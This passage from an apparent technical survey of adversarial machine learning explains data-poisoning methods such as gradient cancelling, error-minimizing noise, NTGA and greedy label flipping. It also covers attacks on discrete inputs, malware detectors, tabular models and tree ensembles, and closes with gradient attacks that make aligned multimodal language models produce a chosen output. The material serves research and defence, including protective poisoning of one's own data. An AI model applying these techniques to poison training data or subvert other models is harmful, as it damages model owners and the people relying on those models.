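When g · θ = 0.014, the attacker needs at least 5 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, however extreme the inputs. A penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² adds λ‖θ‖² to g · θ, which raises this minimum. If g · θ is negative, there is no minimum, because points with a very negative t can contribute as much as the attacker needs. Least squares also has no minimum, because a point with a large enough error can have a gradient of any size.

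The limit applies to particular target parameters, so it is a poor guide to how far an attacker can lower accuracy. The quantity g · θ is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the parameters grow in proportion, so it is large for a model that is confidently wrong. If the attacker scales θ down, the predicted labels stay the same but the model becomes less confident, and the limit falls toward zero. Lu and colleagues halved the target parameters of a classifier for handwritten digits, which lowered their estimated limit from 115% to 54%. With 3% poison, the drop in accuracy then grew from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points.

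The same argument applies to the last layer of a neural network, where it gives a condition that is necessary but may not be sufficient. With ten classes, a poisoned point can contribute up to about 1.1 instead of 0.28, so the proven limit is about a quarter as high. Lu and colleagues still use the two-class constant in their estimates because it matched their experiments better, so the 115% and 54% figures are rules of thumb for ten classes.

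### What gradient cancelling achieved

Lu and colleagues added poison to the clean training data, trained new models from scratch and measured how many percentage points of test accuracy they lost. At 100%, there are as many poisoned images as clean ones:

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Loss with the target parameters | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 100% | Matching, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
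| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 3.33 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 6.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 5.53 |

Gradient matching was designed for single targets, so Lu and colleagues had to adapt it by replacing the target's gradient with that of a reversed loss on the clean data. The method matches only the gradient's direction, so it doesn't steer the retrained model toward particular parameters. In a small linear regression, it produced a different model for each share of poisoned data, whereas gradient cancelling reached the chosen model every time.

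These results depend heavily on poison images with pixel values that no real image could have. To cancel the clean gradient g, the poison's average gradient must be −g/r, so at 3% it must be 33 times as long as g. In logistic regression, the gradient of one image has length s‖x‖, which is easy to increase by making pixels far brighter than white or darker than black. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss of accuracy at 3% fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network.

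Engstrom and colleagues required valid pixel values from the start in their CIFAR-10 test, and gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. They attribute the difference from Lu and colleagues' result to the pixel limits, but clipping only halved the damage on MNIST, so the difference in training procedures may also have contributed. Metagradients did far more damage under the same limits, so valid images can be much more harmful than the ones gradient cancelling finds.

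Clipped poison does less damage, but SEVER, a defense that removes training examples with unusual gradients, is less effective against it. For logistic regression, SEVER recovered 9.98 of the 22.79 percentage points of accuracy lost to unclipped poison, but only 1.62 of the 11.28 lost to clipped poison.

### Making a whole data set useless

The same tools can serve people who publish images but don't want anyone to train on them. The owner perturbs every image slightly, usually by at most 8/255 per pixel, and leaves the labels correct. The aim is that a network trained on the published images does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers have tried two opposite objectives for this:

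- **Error-minimizing noise** solves min over θ, min over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y). The owner alternates between training a surrogate network for a few steps and changing the noise, with the network held fixed, to lower its loss. The noise soon identifies the class so well that the network has little reason to learn anything else.
- **Adversarial examples as poison** solve max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is a network already trained on clean data. This is an ordinary PGD attack on the training images and needs no further training.

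Both can work because a new network learns the perturbation instead of the picture. An adversarial perturbation contains fragile features of another class, and the network learns to treat them as signs of the original label. This association is wrong because the labels stay the same. In the experiment described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels to match such features, so the network learned something useful.

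Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, tested how easily a simple model can pick up the perturbations. Logistic regression fitted the labels of 48.04% of clean CIFAR-10 training images, 99.98% of images with error-minimizing noise and 76.12% of adversarial examples. The two higher figures support the idea that the perturbations act as shortcuts, but a shortcut needn't be linear. Logistic regression fitted only 48.75% of images protected by another method, based on autoregressive noise, which is almost the same as for clean images.

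### Predicting the trained network with a kernel

Both methods rely on a particular surrogate network. The neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), introduced by Yuan and Wu, replaces it with a formula for the average behaviour of very wide networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel

K(a, b) = average over random θ of ∇θf(a) · ∇θf(b)

where f is the network's output. The kernel measures how much a training step on image a changes the output for image b. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training, so the result of training has a closed form. For squared loss, step size η and training time t, the average prediction on validation images V after training on data D with labels Y is

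K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · (I − exp(−ηt K_DD)) · Y

The owner differentiates the validation loss through this expression and moves the training images to raise it, without training any network.

For a linear model, the kernel is just the dot product. Suppose the only training image is (1, 0), with label 1, and the validation image is (0.8, 0.6). After long training, the prediction is 0.8/1 = 0.8. If the owner moves the training image to (0.9, −0.3), the prediction falls to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

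NTGA keeps the kernel fixed, but in real networks the kernel changes as the network learns new features. NTGA's predictions are therefore only approximate, and a retrained network can learn features that the formula leaves out. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on protected CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 55.32% when the training images were protected with NTGA and 30.76% when they were protected with error-minimizing noise. They also cite a comparison in which NTGA took 5.2 hours to compute its perturbations, while adversarial examples took about half an hour.

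### Removing the protection

Someone who wants to train on protected images can process them first or change the training method. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, compared nine kinds of protection on CIFAR-10, including their own. The table lists accuracy on clean test images, so lower numbers mean better protection:

| Protection | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG compression | Self-supervised learning |
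|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 89.57% | 82.40% | 90.55% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 32.53% | 89.31% | 82.12% | 88.45% |
| Adversarial examples | 12.45% | 85.67% | 81.10% | 75.77% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 18.91% | 34.45% | 80.04% | 86.70% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 32.21% | 29.42% | 43.24% |

Adversarial training works against the first two because it stops rewarding the network for patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. It also defeats NTGA. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, adversarial training on NTGA images gave 83.41% accuracy, compared with about 85% on clean images. Robust error-minimizing noise resists adversarial training because the owner computes it on an adversarially trained surrogate, but converting the images to greyscale and compressing them removes most of its effect. Self-supervised learning trains the network without labels to respond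 similarly to altered versions of the same image, so the network tends to ignore patterns that the alterations destroy.

The strongest protection in the table uses no network gradients. The owner blurs all the images of a class with the same random filter, then fits a second filter by least squares to sharpen them again. The sharpening can't be perfect, and it leaves traces that differ between classes. Huang and colleagues tested this only against countermeasures not designed for it. They didn't try to estimate and reverse the filters, or to clean the images with a diffusion model. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that diffusion cleaning is effective against NTGA and both kinds of noise above.

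The owner faces the same difficulty as someone who proposes a defence against adversarial examples. Once the images are public, the owner can't change them, while the trainer can spend years looking for a countermeasure. Results also vary widely between networks. Adversarial examples reduced accuracy to 12.45% in the table, but only to 76.56% with Hapuarachchi and Xiong's pretrained ResNet-50.

### Why a few clean images change the result

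Protecting a whole data set is a very different task from poisoning a small part of one. Huang and colleagues protected only some of the CIFAR-10 training images and left the rest clean:

| Share protected | Imperfect restoration | Adversarial examples | Training on the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.39% | 12.45% | – |
| 80% | 85.70% | 88.11% | 77.36% |
| 60% | 89.89% | 90.72% | 87.84% |
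| 20% | 93.07% | 92.57% | 92.38% |

When one training image in five is clean, most of the protection disappears. The clean images don't contain the shortcut, so the network has to learn real shapes to classify them. The protected images still contain those shapes, so they now help the trainer. With 80% of the images protected, training on the mixed data gave an accuracy 8 to 11 points higher than training on the clean images alone.

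An attacker who poisons a small fraction of the data designs each poisoned image to outweigh the clean majority. Protective noise only has to be easier to learn than the pictures, and it fails once learning the noise is no longer enough to fit the training data. Its success on a fully protected data set is therefore no evidence that a few such images could damage a large model. It also offers little to a person who wants to spoil a whole model but whose photographs make up a small part of a scraped collection. Protecting one's own material may be more realistic. Huang and colleagues cite work on artists' images which found that individuals could protect their own data even when most other art was unprotected.

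### Protecting control-system data

An operator who sets up a decoy controls everything an eavesdropper records, so clean data are less of a problem. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues tested this on a simulated electric motor in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*. To prepare for a covert attack, the eavesdropper trains a network to predict the motor's speed from earlier signals.

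The defender trains 30 such networks on clean recordings and holds them fixed. For each speed reading in the two seconds after the motor switches on or off, the defender averages the input gradients of the prediction error over all 30 networks. The perturbation is proportional to this average, and the defender can keep only the largest quarter of the changes with little loss of effect. As with adversarial examples used as poison, the defender maximizes the error of models that are already trained, hoping the perturbation will also mislead new ones.

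Fernandes and colleagues tried 12 combinations of perturbation size and sparsity. The largest prediction error under their designed perturbation was a median of 2.14 times that under Gaussian noise of equal strength. This comparison somewhat favours the designed perturbation, because they excluded eight networks with very large errors, all trained on data with random noise. The perturbation also worked against N4SID, a standard method for fitting linear models to such signals, although it was not designed to attack N4SID. The median ratio was higher, at 9.08, but the errors were generally smaller. This comparison is cleaner than the first because N4SID needs no random initialization and the researchers excluded none of its fits.

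The defender's networks had the same architecture and training procedure as the eavesdropper's, so the results for neural networks don't show how well the method transfers to other designs. The perturbation also has nearly the same shape each time the motor switches on, so an eavesdropper could make it stand out from ordinary noise by lining up many of these moments and averaging them. The method is meant only for decoys, because false readings could disturb the process in a working plant.

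## Discrete inputs and restricted changes

Mei and Zhu's gradient attack on convex learners works only if the attacker can change the data by arbitrarily small amounts. This is possible with a wine's alcohol content, but an email's label can only be "spam" or "not spam". Mei and Zhu therefore left changes to labels for future work. Words, categories and whole-number counts cause the same problem, in training data and in the inputs to a trained model.

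The formula for the loss usually accepts any number as a label, so the attacker can still compute a derivative with respect to the label. But the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and the attacker has to switch the label from one class to another. Suppose that logistic regression gives a score of z = 5 to an example with the label y = +1. The loss is log(1 + exp(−yz)). Extrapolating from its slope at y = +1 gives a rise of about 0.07 when the label changes to −1, but the actual rise is 5.

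Text models turn each word into a vector, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. Suppose for simplicity that embeddings are single numbers, that the current word is at 0, and that a word at e changes the loss by e − ½e². The slope at 0 is 1, which gives:

| Replacement word | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
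| At 3 | +3 | −1.5 |

The gradient predicts the effect of switching to a nearby word fairly well, but it can rank a distant word as the best replacement even when that word would lower the loss instead of raising it. PGD takes a small step and then computes a new gradient, but the attacker can't do this if there are no words in between.

### Images after saving

Digital images are discrete too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DMS* that the file formats AI researchers use most (JPEG, PNG and BMP) store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a pixel by 0.4/255, saving the image rounds the change to zero, while a change of 0.6/255 becomes 1/255.

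Rounding can remove a very small perturbation almost completely. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, this distance is a change of about 0.16 brightness steps per value.

With larger perturbations, rounding adds only a small error to each pixel, and these errors mostly cancel. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, rounding typically shifts the score by about 0.0006, while a full sign step of 8/255 shifts it by 0.96. Rounding therefore matters only if the image is barely across the decision boundary, which is where minimum-norm attacks stop. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes moves such images back into the correct class but makes almost no difference when the distortion is large.

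Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 public attack tools with their default settings. Rounding reduced the success rate of 14, and eight of these lost more than half of their successes. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign steps of whole brightness levels | 100% | 100% |
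| Fast gradient sign method | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the attacks. The fast gradient sign method lost a few successes because its ε of 0.3 equals 76.5 brightness steps, which is not a whole number. It lost none when ε was 76/255.

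The 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack probably understates how well the method works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes a repair step that searches greedily among images with whole-number pixel values near the rounded one, and its success rates count only images that still work after rounding. Bu and colleagues ran the released code with its default settings.

An attacker can also use the gradient to decide which way to round. If a pixel has changed by 0.4 steps and the loss rises with its brightness, the attacker rounds the change up to 1 instead of down to 0. In tests with 14 attack methods and ten models, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that this preserved more of the attacks' success than ordinary rounding. It makes the perturbation larger, but the perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ budget if that budget is a whole number of steps. *Adversarial Images through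 Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the rounding as an optimization problem. If each of n values can go up or down, there are 2ⁿ possible images, and the aim is to find the least detectable one that still fools the network.

Rounding also affects exact verification. A proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance also covers images with whole-number pixel values, but a counterexample may have fractional values and stop working when they are rounded to save the image. Bu and colleagues tested one verifier that had found counterexamples for 42% of the images, and none of those counterexamples worked after rounding.

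JPEG compression changes an image more than pixel rounding does, and poisoned photographs usually go through it when people post them online. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes perturbations meant to stop others from training an image generator on someone's photographs. The optimization simulates compression and treats the rounding step as the identity when computing derivatives, as attackers do with rounding inside a defence. The evaluation uses the generator's denoising loss as a proxy for the quality of its images, so the evidence of protection is indirect.

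### Relaxing and rounding

In a relaxation, the attacker treats a discrete choice as continuous in order to use gradients, then rounds the result. Koh and colleagues did this in their attacks on filtered text data, where each feature is the number of times a word occurs. They let the counts take any nonnegative value during the search, then rounded each count at random, so that 2.3 became 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7.

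This keeps the average count at 2.3, which largely preserves the poison's effect on a support vector machine. But rounding also tends to move the point farther from its class average. Each count with fractional part p adds p(1 − p) to the squared distance on average, so a thousand counts of 0.1 add 90. A squared distance of 10 would then rise to about 100, and a filter that removes distant points may catch the poison.

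Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance after rounding. This limit is piecewise linear, so a linear program can handle it, and the solutions tend to be close to whole numbers. Rounding also scatters tightly clustered poisoned points, so the team included two or three copies of each rounded point. They fixed the labels at the start instead of relaxing them, and tried different proportions of positive and negative poison.

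Engstrom and colleagues avoid rounding at the end by keeping the data set discrete throughout. They use metagradients to choose how many copies of each example a training set should contain. They train on whole-number counts and give every example an additional weight of zero at one training step. The zero weights don't change training, but the metagradient with respect to them shows whether a little more of each example would raise or lower the final loss. They then add or remove one copy of each example in a random subset, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the counts are (1, 0, 2) and the metagradient has the signs (−, +, −), updating all three gives (2, 0, 3). The second count stays at 0 because it can't be negative.

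This update ignores the size of the metagradient, and adding a whole copy is a much larger change than the derivative describes. The update still worked for choosing data to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter language model. Compared with training on all the data, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning test. An attacker could reverse the signs to select harmful data, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't try this. Their poisoning attack changed pixels and let labels be mixtures of classes, so they didn't need to convert the results back to discrete choices.

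### Ranking and searching

The attacker can also use the gradient only to make a shortlist. If g is the gradient at the current word's embedding, the estimated effect of a replacement is

g · (e_new − e_old)

The attacker computes this estimate for every candidate, then runs the model on the few with the highest estimates. In the example above, running the model would rule out the word at 3. But the attacker will still miss a good replacement if its estimate is too low for it to be tested, and the two best individual replacements may not make the best pair.

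Bu and colleagues searched directly among images with whole-number pixel values, without using gradients. Their method learns from earlier attempts which regions are promising, and it needs only the class probabilities that the network returns. Its success rate was close to 100% on both MNIST and ImageNet.

For some poisoning problems, a simple search comes with a guarantee. Mei and Zhu consider objectives that are submodular, which means that adding an item to a set helps less (or at least no more) as the set grows. In one attack, they choose a target model h and flip training labels to make the data fit it. The gain from flipping the label y of an example x is

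φ(y, h(x)) − φ(−y, h(x))

where φ is the training loss. For logistic loss this is simply −y · h(x), so a flip helps only if the target model disagrees with the current label. Each flip has a cost, and the attacker has a total budget, which makes this the knapsack problem. The greedy method repeatedly flips the label with the highest gain per unit of cost.

Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible gain. The guarantee holds only if the attacker also compares the greedy selection with the best single flip and keeps the better of the two, a step their description omits. Suppose the budget is 10, one flip has a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a gain of 10 and a cost of 10. The greedy method takes the first flip because it has the higher gain per unit of cost. The remaining budget of 9 is then too small for the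 second flip, so the method achieves only 20% of the best possible gain.

The guarantee also applies only to the gain, not to the model the victim learns. Another model may fit the flipped data even better than the target does. Like the less compute-intensive objectives for neural networks, this attack avoids the bilevel problem by fixing the parameters in advance.

In a test on 699 breast tumour records, the aim was to reverse the sign of one feature's weight. Greedy label flips moved the weight toward its target much faster than random flips for both logistic regression and a support vector machine, while no other weight changed by more than 0.2. The budget was large, roughly 18% of that needed to flip every label.

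For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, the objective describes the trained model exactly. Suppose the attacker adds examples from a fixed pool, all with a positive label. Each new example changes the predictions for inputs that the classifier had labelled negative and that are closer to the new example than to any original one. If example A changes the predictions for inputs 1, 2 and 3, and example B for 3 and 4, adding both changes four predictions, not five. The greedy method therefore favours examples whose changes overlap little.

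Mei and Zhu added 40 images of 7s, labelled as 1s, to a training set of 1s and 7s. These images, less than 1% of the data, changed roughly 4% of the predictions on validation images. The selected 7s were spread fairly evenly. A mislabelled 7 far from other images affects few predictions, and in a crowded region correctly labelled 7s are usually closer to the images being classified. In a test on hotel reviews, 40 added reviews, about 2% of the data, changed roughly 14% of the predictions.

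### Restrictions that a norm leaves out

A change can be small and still be impossible to make. For an image, a norm and a valid pixel range cover most of what the attacker must respect, but a malicious program also has to keep running and doing its work, as Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, stress. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sort the restrictions on real objects into four kinds:

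- the changes available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the properties that must stay the same, such as what the program does;
- plausibility to a person who inspects the result;
- survival of ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

The second restriction is hard to check because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore rely on tests.

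A malware detector converts a program into a list of features, and the gradient describes how to change those features rather than the program itself. The conversion is typically neither differentiable nor invertible, so there may be no working program with the features the attacker wants. Adding a piece of code to change one feature also changes others. If the intended change lowers the detector's score by 2 but two side effects raise it by 0.7 and 0.5, the net reduction is only 0.8. The attacker therefore has to evaluate the combined effect of each piece of code instead of single features.

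Pierazzi and colleagues did this by transplanting existing code into Android apps. In experiments with 170,000 apps, they evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and producing a modified app took minutes on average. They also argue that limiting how much the features change is less relevant here, because a program can gain many features and still do the same thing.

In tables of data, some columns must not change and others depend on each other. If a monthly payment is the loan amount divided by the number of months n, the attacker can't change the amount alone. A gradient can take this into account when the rule is a smooth formula:

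dJ/d(amount) = ∂J/∂(amount) + (1/n) · ∂J/∂(payment)

With n = 12 and partial derivatives of 1 and −24, the total derivative is −1. An attacker who ignored the payment would move the amount in the wrong direction.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tables were adapted from image attacks, and suggests that small modifications may often be enough. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) gives a reason for caution, because it shows that a gradient attack alone can miss nearly every adversarial example. It combines a gradient attack that respects the table's rules with an existing search method, and the combination did better than all existing attacks in 17 of 20 settings. In the most extreme case, the combination lowered accuracy by 96.1 percentage points more than the gradient attack alone. Its largest advantage over the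 search alone was 21.9 points.

Physical measurements have similar dependencies. If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level must rise, and a false reading that breaks this rule can reveal the attack even if the change is tiny. When the attacker alters an object instead of its digital image, the change must also work across different angles, distances and lighting. Bu and colleagues describe attacks that simulate these variations during optimization by averaging over random transformations, as described earlier.

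### Small changes that alter the meaning

A change with a small norm can still change the correct answer. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and one extra zero turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg. If the model then gives a different answer, that answer may be right, in which case the altered input isn't an adversarial example.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested DeepFool on records of criminal defendants. The attack changed the race or sex of some defendants because nothing in its objective prevented it. The altered record describes a different person, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the model is sensitive to small errors in one person's record, though it may reveal that the model relies on race or sex. An attacker or evaluator can avoid this by choosing in advance which columns must stay unchanged. Free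 text has no such columns, so someone has to check whether the edited text still means the same thing.

### Models without a useful derivative

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and gives a constant answer within each box. Its derivative is zero except at the thresholds, but an attacker can still find adversarial examples for a single tree by computing the distance from the input to every box with a different answer. For the input (5, 1) and a box with x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 2, the ℓ∞ distance is 2.

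Many practical models add up the outputs of many trees. A hundred trees with eight boxes each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of boxes, although no input can satisfy most of them. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a standard solution that writes the trees as linear inequalities and uses a mixed-integer solver to minimize the ℓ∞ distance. The problem is NP-hard, so the solver may run out of time. If it finishes, it finds the exact minimum, which gradient attacks on neural networks can't guarantee.

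Poisoning attacks on decision trees are harder to formulate, because a small change to the data can leave every threshold's effect unchanged or restructure the whole tree. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had tested tree ensembles only with general attacks that work on any type of model, since the usual bilevel attacks need derivatives. The paper's attack, the first designed for tree ensembles, did clearly more damage than the general attacks.

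### Language models that accept images and audio

A language model that accepts only text has discrete inputs, so an attacker has to rely on the workarounds above. Many current models also accept images or audio, which they convert into vectors and process together with the embeddings of the words. Every step of this conversion is usually differentiable, so the attacker can compute a gradient from the model's output back to the pixels or the waveform and make small changes there.

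*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that an optimized image could make the attacked model produce a chosen output, although saving the image in 8-bit form could disrupt this. The researchers considered the attack's success unsurprising because it was a white-box attack on a single model and prompt, and they treated other prompts and models as a separate test. Success on a model with public parameters is therefore weak evidence that the image would transfer to a closed one.
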